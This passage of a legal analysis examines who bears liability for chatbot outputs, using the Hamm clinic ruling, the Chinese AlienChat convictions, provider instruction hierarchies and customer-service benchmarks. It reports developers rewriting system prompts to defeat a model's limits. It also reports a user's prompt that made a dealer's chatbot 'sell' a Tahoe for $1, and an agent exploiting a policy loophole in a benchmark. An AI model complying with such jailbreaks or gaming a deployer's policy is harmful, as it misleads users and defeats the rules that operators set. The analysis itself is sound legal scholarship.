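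The judgment does not record how often the chatbot made the error. All three answers in evidence were false, which suggests a frequent error, but the association had no reason to submit correct ones. The answers also seem to come from a single conversation, in which the first mistake could have influenced the next two. The court's conclusion is still persuasive here because any sensible test would have included such a predictable question. If the question were obscure or the error very rare, a quick repair would be weak evidence of what the company should have done earlier.

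The repair also had a drawback that the court did not discuss. A filter that blocks the word "Facharzt" presumably also blocks it in a true statement about a colleague who holds the title. The filter would still allow a sentence calling the directors "fully qualified plastic surgeons", which could mislead patients just as badly.

### Does the ruling discourage repairs?

If a court can use a repair as evidence against the company that made it, companies might hesitate to make repairs. American federal courts address this problem with Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which bars claimants from using a later safety measure to prove negligence or a defect. But a court may admit the same evidence to prove that the defendant had control or that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes that point. The court in Hamm used Aesthetify's repair for those two purposes, so Rule 407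 might not have excluded it.

A deployer would gain little by leaving a known error in place. Each new false answer would strengthen the case against the deployer, and the claimant could still try to prove control with other evidence, such as the existing prompt or the contract with the integrator.

German procedure creates a more serious problem for deployers. Courts presume that a business that has broken the Act will do so again, and normally only a signed undertaking with a penalty removes the presumption. Aesthetify corrected its chatbot within 13 days but refused to sign the undertaking, so it still faced an injunction. That refusal exposed it to a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach of the court's order. Signing is also risky when the software is unpredictable, because the company promises to pay if the statement reappears. Either risk gives a company good reason to add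 a filter and not rely on a prompt instruction alone.

### How far the ruling reaches

DLA Piper sees the Hamm judgment and *Moffatt* as signs that courts are effectively holding companies strictly liable for their website chatbots' statements. This is roughly right for an injunction, which requires no fault, but an injunction only prohibits future conduct. No patient took part in the Hamm case, nobody claimed damages, and the €260 Aesthetify had to pay covered the warning letter.

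Damages under the same Act require intent or negligence, and section 8(2), which made the integrator's errors count against Aesthetify, does not apply to damages claims. A patient seeking compensation would have to show that somebody had been careless, so the company's testing would matter. The testing could also matter if the chatbot broke the court's order, because the fine applies only to culpable breaches. California makes a similar distinction in a 2025 statute, AB 316. According to DLA Piper, a defendant there may not argue that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but may still present evidence about foreseeability.

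Under the ruling, a German consumer association could stop the broadband company's chatbot from telling customers that cancellation is free when it is not. The customer who had already cancelled would need a different legal ground to avoid the €240 fee.

The court expressly left open whether a deployer is responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a slanted question. It considered the three questions in this case neutral. The second is arguably not neutral, because it assumes that the doctors have a specialist title, although the chatbot had already said so by then. Language models often answer as if a false assumption in the question were true, so the parties may dispute the wording of the questions whenever the claimant's own staff tested the chatbot.

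The ruling also applies only to unfair competition law. Klingebiel thinks the principle could spread to data protection, consumer contracts and the protection of personality rights, and Eckert expects Swiss courts to reach a similar result. Germany's Aachen Regional Court has since taken a different route in a personality rights case. According to Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*, it held in September 2026 that Google was liable for a false AI answer about a doctor because Google had failed to act after a specific complaint. Aesthetify, by contrast, was liable for answers given before anyone had complained. The Aachen judges drew on LG München I (2026), a Munich ruling against Google.

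The Hamm court gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the questions about attribution were new. The dental trade magazine ZWP online expects a leading decision from that court, but it is unclear whether there will be one. In June 2026, CMS listed the judgment as not final and DLA Piper wrote that the case "remains on appeal", but neither gives a file number, and permission to appeal does not mean that an appeal was filed. The deadline is one month after the court serves its full written judgment and should have expired by mid-November 2026 at the latest, so the ruling is final unless Aesthetify has appealed. An article for insurance brokers, *KI-Chatbots* (2026), still cited the Hamm judgment as the authority in late November.

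## The AlienChat prosecution: prompts that cause unlawful output

On 3 December 2026, the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court upheld prison sentences of four years and 18 months for two people behind AlienChat, a companion app that ran on another company's language model. Users had sexual conversations with the app's characters, and it is a crime in China to produce or spread obscene material for profit. In the Hamm case, the judges treated the clinic's ability to change its chatbot as proof of control. The Shanghai trial court decided what had caused the output, and what the defendants had wanted, from instructions they wrote before the harm occurred.

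### The app and the evidence

AlienChat offered young people AI characters for company and emotional support. Its makers created it in May 2023, connected it to an overseas model and released it through app stores the next month. The press refers to the defendants, the app's main developer and operator, by the pseudonyms Wang and Li. They were deployers, though Chinese regulations call a business in this position a service provider.

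Police arrested both in April 2024 after a user reported the app, and the service closed. By then it had more than 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom had paid. *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026) puts the app's income from membership fees at 3.63 million yuan, or about $520,000.

Users had generated more than four million chat segments, according to 网易's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026), a Southern Metropolis Daily report. In a random sample of 150 paying users, police classified 3,618 of 12,495 segments (29 percent) as obscene, and 141 of the users had at least one such segment.

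The sample is good evidence of how paying members used AlienChat, but weaker evidence about the four million segments as a whole, because the other 92,000 users may have behaved differently. It also cannot show why the figure was 29 percent. The cause could be the prompt, a permissive model or users who came looking for sexual content.

### Producing or disseminating?

The authorities took a long time to settle on an offence. The Beijing News reporter 刘 (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, traced the accusations against Wang:

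| Stage | Offence |
|---|---|
| Police open the case | illegal use of an information network |
| Police detain Wang | producing obscene material for profit |
| Prosecutors approve the arrest | producing and disseminating; illegal use of a network |
| Police pass the file to prosecutors | producing; illegal use of a network |
| Prosecutors file charges | disseminating |
| Trial court, September 2025 | producing |
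| Appeal court, December 2026 | producing and disseminating |

A disseminator may spread material that somebody else made, whereas a producer makes it. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the trial court, the Xuhui District People's Court, acknowledged that the chats lacked the features of dissemination. Each chat was a private conversation between one user and the software. The court therefore replaced the prosecutors' charge with producing.

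It gave two reasons for treating the defendants as producers. One was a regulation on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Under its Article 9, which ComplexDiscovery's *When AI Becomes Accomplice* quotes, service providers bear "the responsibilities of network information content producers". The other was that the defendants had trained the AI to output obscene content and so played a decisive role in producing it. (The court used "trained" loosely, since writing a prompt leaves the model itself unchanged.)

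The regulation is a weak basis for a criminal conviction. It covers every company that runs such a service. If being covered were enough to make someone a producer under criminal law, a careful company whose chatbot produced a single obscene reply despite good filters would be a producer too. The court's finding about what these defendants did supports the verdict much better.

The appeal court added disseminating to the offence but did not change the sentences. Press reports of the judgment do not give its reasons. The judges may have thought that offering such a chatbot to thousands of people spreads obscene material even if each person sees only their own conversation. Article 363 of China's Criminal Law covers disseminating as well as the original act, which may be why the sentences stayed the same. The change matters more to other deployers, who can no longer rely on the privacy of chats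 as a defence to disseminating.

### What the prompt proved

According to 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), the trial judgment states that the defendants wrote and revised system prompts to overcome the model's moral limits. This allowed the model to keep producing obscene content.

On causation, Cao reports that the court cited evidence that the model would not have "continuously generated obscene content" without the repeated revisions. The court thus blamed the prompts for the continuous output, but the model might still have produced such content occasionally without the revisions.

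The court also inferred the defendants' intent from the wording of the prompts. Investigators concluded that the revisions to the prompts were meant to make sexual conversations smoother, not to improve the app's performance. Most of the other evidence concerned what the defendants had failed to do. They reviewed the background descriptions of characters but not the conversations. They also knew the rules but did not carry out the required security assessment or register the service. Unlike these failures, the prompts suggest that the defendants sought obscene output rather than just tolerated it.

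In a civil case, a prompt could also prove the intent needed for deceit. Suppose the broadband company had instructed its chatbot to tell every customer that early cancellation was impossible, although its terms allowed it. A customer who stayed and kept paying could use that instruction as evidence that the company intended to mislead her. An instruction to answer in one sentence might lead to an equally false reply, but it would be evidence of carelessness at most.

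Sun and colleagues cite AlienChat as a case where the court placed the fault with the system's developer rather than the underlying model. This fits their definitions, which treat a prompt as part of the system. But only Wang and Li were on trial, so their conviction does not clear the model's provider.

### The defence on appeal

Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, said Wang had revised the prompts to make the characters livelier and better at meeting users' emotional needs. According to the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, Zhou also argued that the foreign models behind AlienChat were themselves prone to pornographic replies at the time, and said testimony from technical experts supported this. If so, the app might have produced similar output even with a harmless prompt.

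When the appeal opened on 14 January 2026, Zhou asked the court to hear experts and to allow an experiment on how the prompts affected the output. The court adjourned to consider the technical questions. When it resumed on 21 May, it heard an expert, who testified mainly about whether the model had obvious defects. Zhou told the Southern Metropolis Daily that the court itself had found the expert. Accounts of that hearing do not mention an experiment.

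The convictions suggest that the judges did not accept the model's tendencies as a defence. They may have doubted that the model had such tendencies, or they may have thought that anyone who writes instructions to overcome a model's limits is responsible, however weak they are. The second view would help a provider far more, because the deployer would be responsible even if the model was badly protected.

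### What an experiment would compare

Zhang describes the proposed experiment as a check on whether identical prompts would necessarily lead to pornographic content. That test of causation is too strict, because a prompt might lead to obscene replies in only a third of conversations and still be the reason for nearly all the obscene replies.

Comparing the same conversations with and without the prompt would be more useful. Testers would run real messages from AlienChat's users through the same version of the model, repeating each conversation many times because the replies vary. Reviewers would then classify the replies by the standard the police had used, without knowing which were generated with the prompt.

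The version without the disputed instructions should still tell the model to play a companion with a name and a personality, so that the testers can separate the effect of those instructions from the effect of playing a character. This comparison would also test Wang's explanation, because instructions written only to make the characters livelier should not greatly increase the share of obscene replies.

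If *p*₁ is the share of obscene segments with the disputed instructions and *p*₀ the share without them, the instructions account for (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ of the obscene output. Suppose *p*₁ is 29 percent, as in the police sample. The values of *p*₀ below are invented:

| Obscene without the instructions (*p*₀) | Share due to the instructions | Implication for the deployer | Implication for the provider |
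|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | The instructions caused nearly all the obscene output, as the trial court believed | The model's limits mostly worked until the deployer overcame them |
| 15% | 48% | The instructions roughly doubled the output | The model contributed about as much as the prompt |
| 27% | 7% | The instructions made little difference | The model would have produced most of it anyway |

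The last result would seriously weaken the trial court's finding on causation, but it would not necessarily lead to an acquittal. Wang and Li had still chosen the model, charged for access to it and failed to review its output. Even if the instructions had no effect, they would still be evidence of what whoever wrote them wanted. The provider would face harder questions about its safeguards, but a claimant or prosecutor would still need a legal ground for holding it liable.

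Zhou also blamed the users, saying they had steered the conversations towards sex. Testers could examine this by adding ordinary messages about work or the weather. If the chatbot turned those conversations sexual only when it had the disputed instructions, the users' requests would explain little. If it turned conversations sexual only when users asked, both the requests and the instructions might have been necessary. Testing the same requests without the instructions would show whether the model would otherwise have refused.

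Old conversations are hard to replay, however, because a user's tenth message responds to the chatbot's ninth reply and may make no sense after a different one. Testers could keep the original conversation and compare only the next reply, but the earlier part might already contain obscene text that the prompt had helped produce. The model might then continue in the same style even without the prompt, making the prompt look less important than it was. Simulated users would avoid this problem, but they might not behave like AlienChat's customers.

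The model tested would also have to be the one AlienChat used in 2023 and 2024. By the time of the appeal, the provider could have changed or retired it, and results from a newer model with stronger limits would be weak evidence about the old one. A deployer that may later want to blame the model should record which version it used and test it while still available.

### Doubts about criminal liability

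Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, told The Beijing News that the developers had merely provided a tool and at most helped users generate pornographic content. Yan found it questionable to punish the helpers when nobody had charged the users. The objection is serious because helping somebody is normally a crime only if that person commits a crime.

The trial court avoided the difficulty by treating the defendants as producers in their own right. This is persuasive only if they did substantially more than supply a tool. If a company leaves a model's limits in place and a determined user uses tricks to get an obscene reply from its chatbot, the company looks much more like Yan's helper. Wang and Li are harder to describe that way if, as the court found, they deliberately overcame the model's limits and charged for the result.

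Zhou questioned whether private conversations had harmed anyone, and thought a warning or an order to correct the app would have been enough for a start-up that had not developed the model. The trial court responded to the question of harm by saying that the amount of obscene material, the number of members and the income were all far above the criminal thresholds. Xu Hao, a Beijing lawyer whom Cao interviewed, argued that the platform was public even if each chat was private, and that unchecked content could harm users, especially minors.

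Zhou's suggestion of a warning is reasonable for a deployer that overlooked a risk. It is less convincing for one that wrote instructions to produce unlawful output, which is why the dispute over the prompts' purpose mattered so much. In Germany, a company may risk prosecution even without giving such instructions. A study of AI-generated child abuse images found that technology companies can be prosecuted there if they tolerate this misuse, according to the University of Passau's summary, *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?*

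### Later Chinese convictions

A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang, has since convicted six people on nearly the same reasoning as the Shanghai trial court. Their service, which opened in January 2025, let paying users chat with sexual characters and generate images. 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports that the service produced more than 370,000 still images and earned about 170,000 yuan. Examiners classified more than 72 percent of 12,500 sampled stills as obscene.

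The defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output and had directly caused it. It said they had produced obscene material by overcoming the model's limits. The framework argument alone would apply to every chatbot deployer, since they all set limits within which users act. As in Shanghai, these defendants differ from an ordinary deployer because they set out to defeat the model's safeguards.

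The Yuyao court convicted the six only of producing, and none appealed. Their sentences, which ranged from three years and one month to three years and ten months, were close to the longer AlienChat sentence, even though AlienChat had collected about 21 times as much money.

The judge who handled the case warned against relying too heavily on the number of items, because AI can generate huge quantities with little effort. The judge said courts should distinguish mass production from output made on request, and public distribution from closed conversations. AlienChat's replies were made on request in closed conversations, so this approach would favour its makers on sentencing, though not necessarily on guilt.

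马关发布's *用AI生成动漫角色淫秽图片售卖获利，陈某等7人获刑* (2026) describes seven people in Jinhua, also in Zhejiang, who were convicted after they generated obscene images of anime characters with AI and sold them. Their case doesn't raise the same question, because they used the software themselves and there was no separate user to blame.

China's special rules for companion chatbots also took effect on 15 July 2026, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026). *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) argues that the rules do not make clear enough which companies they regulate, and proposes different duties for direct and indirect providers. Depending on how lawmakers define those terms, the company that runs a companion app could have different duties from the one that supplies its model.

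## What deployers may instruct a model to do, and how well it obeys

The court convicted two people in the AlienChat case partly because it read their prompts as attempts to get unlawful content out of the model. Most deployers write more routine prompts, such as an instruction to discuss only broadband contracts. For them, blame depends more on which instructions the provider allows and how reliably the model follows them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules on what deployers may instruct their models to do, and researchers have measured how reliably models comply, mostly with simulated customers.

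### How OpenAI ranks instructions

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, which Newsroom America lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions do not cover a situation. The order in which instructions prevail hardly changed. Mowshowitz calls it "fundamentally unchanged", so the detailed account that OpenAI (2025) gave a year earlier is still a good guide to it:

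| Level | Where the instruction comes from | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | the Model Spec | nobody | do not break the law |
| System | OpenAI | OpenAI | apply stricter rules to younger users |
| Developer | the deployer or its integrator | OpenAI | discuss only broadband contracts |
| User | the customer | OpenAI and the deployer | explain the fee in simpler words |
| Guideline | defaults in the Model Spec | anyone above, even by implication | admit uncertainty |
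| No authority | retrieved or quoted text, the model's earlier replies | does not apply | a sentence in an old handbook |

When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher level, or the later one if both come from the same level. In one of OpenAI's examples, a car dealer has authorised a chatbot to offer deals from a catalogue, and a user tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. The model should refuse, because the dealer's instructions outrank the user's.

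The lowest level can surprise deployers. Suppose the broadband company's staff handbook says that unclear cases must go to the contracts team. If the search program retrieves that page and passes it to the model as quoted text, the model should not treat the sentence as an order. A company that wants its chatbot to hand over unclear cases has to say so in the system prompt, or at least tell the model there to follow the handbook.

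The 2026 version also covers what a model concludes from memories and earlier chats. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), preferences that the model infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. Even if the chatbot has inferred that a customer likes short answers, it should obey the company's instruction to mention every exception to a fee waiver.

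*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) points out that most of the rules remain defaults that deployers and users can change. OpenAI has given two reasons for allowing so much freedom. *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if OpenAI's models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The 2025 Spec adds that deployers who restrict their users too much will be less competitive in an open market. The second reason is plausible for a recipe app, which people can abandon in a minute, but much less plausible for a customer halfway through a two-year broadband contract, or for somebody who needs a permit from the only office that issues it.

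### What a deployer may and may not order

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says the model should treat a deployer's instructions roughly as a new employee would treat those of a fairly trusted manager. It should follow them even without an explanation, provided that a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. For example, an airline might tell the model not to discuss the weather. A sensible employee given this odd-looking instruction would guess that the airline does not want to appear to be predicting delays. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the model should give it.

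Under both companies' rules, a deployer may give the chatbot a name and a personality, restrict it to one subject and set its tone. It may also make the chatbot favour the deployer's business. In OpenAI's example, the model follows a store's instructions not to bring up competitors and to steer customers who ask about them towards the store's own products, without disparaging anyone.

A deployer cannot authorise what the provider's highest rules forbid. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who tells the model that it is a library assistant and may output any book in full. The model should still offer a summary instead of reproducing the book, because the rule on respecting creators' rights ranks higher. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version of OpenAI's rules puts more emphasis on breaking the law and exposing private information in explaining the purpose of root-level rules. OpenAI's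 red lines, which have not changed, also prohibit using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

Anthropic's limits focus more directly on the user. An operator may restrict how Claude helps users but may not use it to work against them. Regardless of the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. It should not deny being an AI to a person who sincerely asks, deceive users in ways that damage their interests, or help the operator violate consumer protection law at their expense.

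OpenAI gives some comparable assurances only for its own products. It promises ChatGPT users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and transparency about the important rules behind the model's behaviour. It encourages deployers to follow the same principles but does not require them to, as long as they comply with its usage policies. The broadband customer may therefore have fewer published protections on her provider's website than in ChatGPT, even if the same model answers her.

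Slanted answers are harder to classify. Newsroom America reports that the model should approach questions objectively by default, but deployers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective. So the broadband company may have its chatbot openly promote its own router. A chatbot that presents itself as an independent adviser and always recommends that router comes closer to deception, and Anthropic's rules would probably forbid it if it left the customer worse off.

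Rules against deception help only when the model can recognise the deception. Suppose the company's prompt says customers cannot leave before their contract ends, but the contract terms let them leave early for €240. If the model never receives the terms, the false statement looks like any other fact about the company, and the model will repeat it even if it strictly follows its honesty rules. If retrieval also supplies the terms, the model can see the contradiction and should not mislead the customer. The provider can train the model to handle such contradictions properly, but can do very little when the model never receives the terms.

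### What responsibility the deployer accepts

In return for this freedom, deployers must agree to Anthropic's usage policies, and by doing so, according to *Claude's Constitution*, they take on responsibility for appropriate use of Claude on their platforms. The September 2025 version of those policies required consumer-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI. It also required a qualified professional to review advice in high-risk fields such as law and healthcare before it reached the person concerned. A clinic whose chatbot gave patients individual medical advice without that review would have broken Anthropic's rules and taken a legal risk.

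A deployer would struggle to sue a provider merely because a model had not behaved as the provider's published rules describe. OpenAI says that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and *Claude's new constitution* (2026) warns that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the document's ideals. Passages about a provider's own intentions and policies may carry more weight, because a company can control these much better than each answer its model gives. OpenAI has said that the Spec also contains public commitments of this kind, about its training intent and the limits it places on deployment.

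The rules are probably more useful as evidence, because they record what the provider considered correct behaviour and so help to show whether a particular answer was a malfunction. The warnings can also be evidence against the deployer, who would have difficulty claiming to have believed that the model would always obey.

### How often models follow a company's policy

OpenAI tests how well its models follow its rules. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* describes early tests that used AI-generated and expert-reviewed prompts, scenarios ranging from routine to complex, and a pilot study with more than 1,000 users. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented a new set of tests for the same purpose. A deployer needs to know, more specifically, whether the model will follow the deployer's own refund policy.

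The best-known test of how well models follow a deployer's instructions is τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues published in 2024. One language model plays a customer and another plays a service agent for an online shop or an airline. The agent receives a written policy and tools for looking up and changing bookings or orders. After the conversation, a program checks whether the company's database is in the correct state and, for some tasks, whether the agent told the customer the required information. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, completed about 60 percent of the shop tasks on a single attempt. When each task was attempted eight times, it succeeded every time on only about 25 percent of them.

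Newer models do far better. τ²-bench, a June 2025 successor to τ-bench, added telecoms tasks in which the agent guides customers through changing settings on their own phones. When OpenAI released GPT-5 two months later, it reported that the model scored 96.7 percent on these tasks and that no earlier model had exceeded 49 percent.

These scores are an imperfect guide to liability. An agent can fail because it broke the policy, misunderstood the customer or used a tool incorrectly. It can also pass after saying something false, if it leaves the database correct and mentions the required facts, so the tests can miss the kind of false statement that cost the broadband customer €240. The tests also reward obedience to the company's policy whether or not the policy is fair, so they do not show whether a model would refuse an instruction that harms users.

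Testing for such refusals would require a different design. Researchers could give the model the true contract terms, instruct it to deny them, and count how often it misled the simulated customer. They would also need a version with a legitimate restriction, such as not discussing competitors' prices, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

### Models that guess

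A model can follow its deployer's policy and still face a question the policy does not answer. It then has to admit that it does not know, or guess. OpenAI ranks the possible results, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Its rule of thumb is that the model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does.

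Models differ greatly in how often they guess. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a collection of short and deliberately difficult factual questions:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

A deployer that looked only at the share of right answers would have preferred o4-mini to the newer model, even though o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions it did not get right, o4-mini guessed on 99 percent (75 of 76), compared with 33 percent (26 of 78) for the newer model. Both models are now out of date, and a customer-service chatbot that can look up the company's documents should be wrong much less often than either. But the comparison shows that the choice of model can matter more for liability than an accuracy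 score suggests.

### What 99 percent means

Suppose the broadband company's chatbot gives 100,000 replies a month, and 99 percent of them are correct. The other 1,000 are wrong. If one in twenty of the wrong replies costs a customer €240, then 50 customers a month lose that amount, or €12,000 in total. The company may consider those losses acceptable for a service that replaces hundreds of hours of telephone calls.

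A high success rate is less reassuring when a model has to succeed many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed is *p*ᵏ. At a 99 percent success rate, the chance of no failures is 92 percent over eight attempts and 37 percent over 100.

The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly across tasks, which they usually are not. GPT-4o completed τ-bench shop tasks on about 60 percent of attempts, so by the formula it should have completed a task eight times in a row less than 2 percent of the time. It did so about 25 percent of the time, so some tasks must have been much easier for it than others. The same is probably true of customers' questions, and this affects what a deployer should have discovered before launch.

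If the broadband chatbot always gets one particular question wrong, and 1 percent of customers ask it, the chatbot is 99 percent accurate, but anyone who tried that question once would find the fault. A chatbot with a 1 percent chance of getting any question wrong is just as accurate, but a tester would have to ask it the same question about 300 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an error. The company that launched the first chatbot is therefore much easier to call careless.

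### Four kinds of misaligned output

An output can be wrong because the deployer ordered it, the prompt left a gap, the model disobeyed a clear prompt, or the provider changed the model. The customer usually doesn't need to know the cause. In Hamm, the clinic had to answer for its chatbot even though no one found the cause. The cause matters when the deployer and provider argue over who was at fault and who should ultimately bear the loss.

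When a deployer orders the harmful output, it clearly bears most of the responsibility. Under Hilbert's test of specific intent, that instruction counts more heavily than any other choice in the chain. The provider may still share the blame if the model should have refused under the provider's own rules. For example, the provider's safeguard has also failed if a deployer openly instructs the model to lie to customers about their legal rights and the model complies, but the provider is not at fault if the prompt merely contains a false price.

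Gaps in the instructions are harder to handle, because every prompt leaves something out. Anthropic gave an example when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In one airline task in τ²-bench, the policy barred changes to basic economy flights, and the agent was supposed to refuse a customer who asked for one. But the policy let customers upgrade their cabin, and passengers in a higher cabin could change their flights. The model offered to upgrade the customer first and then change the flight. The test counted this as a failure, although the model had broken no rule in the written policy.

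The airline would be solely to blame for that loophole, since it wrote the policy and knows what its fares are meant to prevent. The same goes for a broadband company that forgets to mention an exception to its fee waiver. But some gaps concern general behaviour that no deployer should have to spell out. A deployer that did not write "do not invent refund rules" has hardly been careless, because OpenAI already instructs the model by default to admit uncertainty. If the model invents a rule anyway, more of the blame belongs to the provider.

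A deployer can weaken those defaults without noticing. OpenAI ranks admitting uncertainty as only a guideline, which an instruction can override by implication. If the prompt demands one confident sentence per answer, the model may reasonably leave out hedges because the prompt implies that the company does not want them. The deployer then bears more responsibility for a false answer than one might expect from a prompt that never mentions uncertainty.

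The case for blaming the provider is strongest when the model disobeys the deployer. Suppose the prompt tells a chatbot never to state a cancellation fee unless its context includes the current terms, and the chatbot states one anyway. The deployer did what it could through instructions. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. On this view, the manufacturer chose the die's shape, though not the result of the roll, and is responsible for risks it knew or should have known about. Hilbert adds that a clear warning about a rare but predictable result might shift responsibility to whoever rolls the die.

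OpenAI's statement that its models do not fully follow the Spec is a warning of this kind, but a very general one. The broadband company cannot tell from it whether the model fails to follow one instruction in 100 or one in 100,000, or which instructions those tend to be. A provider that published failure rates for common customer-service instructions could argue much more convincingly that it had passed on the risk.

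The deployer's share of liability also depends on what else it could have done. The clinic in Hamm used a filter as well as a prompt instruction. The broadband company could go further and have ordinary software fetch the customer's exit fee from the billing system, so that the model never generates the number. A company accepts an avoidable risk when it relies on a written instruction, however clear, for something that cheap software could guarantee.

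A chatbot that passed its tests can start to fail when the provider changes the model, even without releasing a new one. OpenAI can insert system messages that the deployer does not see and revise the defaults that apply when the prompt gives no instruction. The 2026 Spec removes most of the detailed style guidance, so future models may write differently for deployers that never specified a style. It also moves the rule on controlling side effects, such as sending emails or spending money, from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regrets that change but reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference.

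Hilbert argues that a company that removes a model's safeguards should bear more of the liability, and the model's developer less. The same reasoning should apply in reverse. If the deployer chose a dated version, tested it and kept its own prompt unchanged, but the provider altered that version, the blame moves to the provider. The deployer has a weaker case if it chose a product name that always points to the provider's latest model, because it accepted that the model would change and should have repeated its tests.

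Repeated tests are also the best way to prove that a change occurred. Suppose the company runs the same 500 typical questions every month with the same prompt and documents. The chatbot gets 5 wrong in March and 25 wrong in April. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a large difference. If nothing on the company's side has changed, the provider is the likely cause. Without the March results, the company could not distinguish a change in the model from a fault present since launch.

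### Is it fair to blame deployers for a model they cannot inspect?

Deployers can object that this is too much to expect of them, because they did not train the model, cannot examine it and usually cannot retrain it. Hilbert considers a user who asks a health chatbot a neutral question and receives dangerous misinformation. The provider's training and the deployer's decision to use the model for health advice both contributed, but nobody can trace the answer to a specific setting. Hilbert treats this as a problem of proof and would require the companies to show that they took adequate care.

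The usual argument for holding a deployer responsible for a model it did not build is that it chose the model, could test it and decided to launch it. Hilbert compares deployers to parents, who cannot fully control a child but should know whether the child needs glasses before cycling to school. A deployer can likewise find out what its chatbot says about cancellation fees without understanding how the model works.

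This reply is persuasive for predictable questions with serious consequences, because a company can list them in an afternoon and test them in a day. It is weaker for rare errors. A small clinic cannot ask every question 300 times and have somebody check the answers. The provider is better placed to find these errors, because it can collect reports from thousands of deployers and notice a pattern in errors that each deployer has seen only once. If the provider does not tell its customers about a kind of instruction it knows the model regularly ignores, they cannot take the problem into account when they decide whether to launch.

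Testing also cannot give the deployer a model that never errs, because no company sells one. But the deployer can decide which errors to risk. A chatbot that is wrong 1 percent of the time may be good enough to explain how to restart a router. When a customer asks whether she can cancel without paying, the company could instead show her the relevant clause or connect her to an employee. It can make that choice without access to the model's training.

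## When a chatbot's promise binds the company

OpenAI's example of a user who tries to buy a car for $1 closely resembles a real incident. In 2023, the chatbot of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealer, agreed to sell a new Chevrolet at that price. The cases against Air Canada and the German clinic were about false statements, but a buyer who wanted this car would have to argue that the dealer had made a promise and must keep it.

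### False statements and promises

The broadband company's chatbot made a false statement about the company's terms when it told the customer that people who move pay nothing. If it had said "We will waive your fee", that would have been a promise. A customer who sues over a careless false statement can normally recover what she lost by believing it. If she sues on a contract, she can recover what the promise was worth and does not have to prove carelessness.

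Suppose the chatbot offers a new customer a 24-month contract at €30 a month, and the company then bills her its usual €40. If the offer binds the company, the company owes her €10 a month, or €240 in total. If she can only bring a claim for a false statement, the amount depends on what she would otherwise have done. If she would have gone to a competitor that charged €35, she lost €5 a month, or €120 in total. If nobody charged less than €40 and she needed a connection, she lost nothing.

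In English and American law, a promise normally binds a company only if the customer gives something in return. An existing customer who is promised a fee waiver usually gives nothing. Courts make an exception, called promissory estoppel, for someone who has relied on the promise. A customer who cancelled because the chatbot promised to waive the fee would have a good argument that the company cannot charge her, but the argument is much weaker if she would have cancelled anyway.

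### The one-dollar Tahoe

The dealer's chatbot ran on an OpenAI model that Fullpath, an integrator, had adapted for car sales, according to Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots*. According to a Business Insider report in the AI Incident Database, a visitor named White noticed that the chat window was "powered by ChatGPT" and got it to write some computer code. White's screenshots spread online, and other people began to test the chatbot.

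One of them, Chris Bakke, told the chatbot to agree with anything the customer said, however ridiculous, and to end every reply by calling it "a legally binding offer", according to another report in the AI Incident Database. The chatbot then agreed to sell Bakke a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. Bakke was joking, according to MotorBiscuit, and the dealer soon dropped the chatbot. About a day after the flaw became public, journalists found that Fullpath's chatbots were refusing questions unrelated to cars (AI Incident Database).

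No court appears to have considered the deal, but the California Supreme Court had already explained how to decide whether a car dealer has made an offer. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp* (2001), it asked whether the person who received a communication had reason to believe that the sender meant it as an offer. The sender's private intentions do not matter, so the dealer could not escape the deal simply because no employee had intended to make an offer. But Bakke had dictated the chatbot's reply, including the words "legally binding", so it gave him no reason to believe that the dealer wanted to sell a Tahoe for a dollar.

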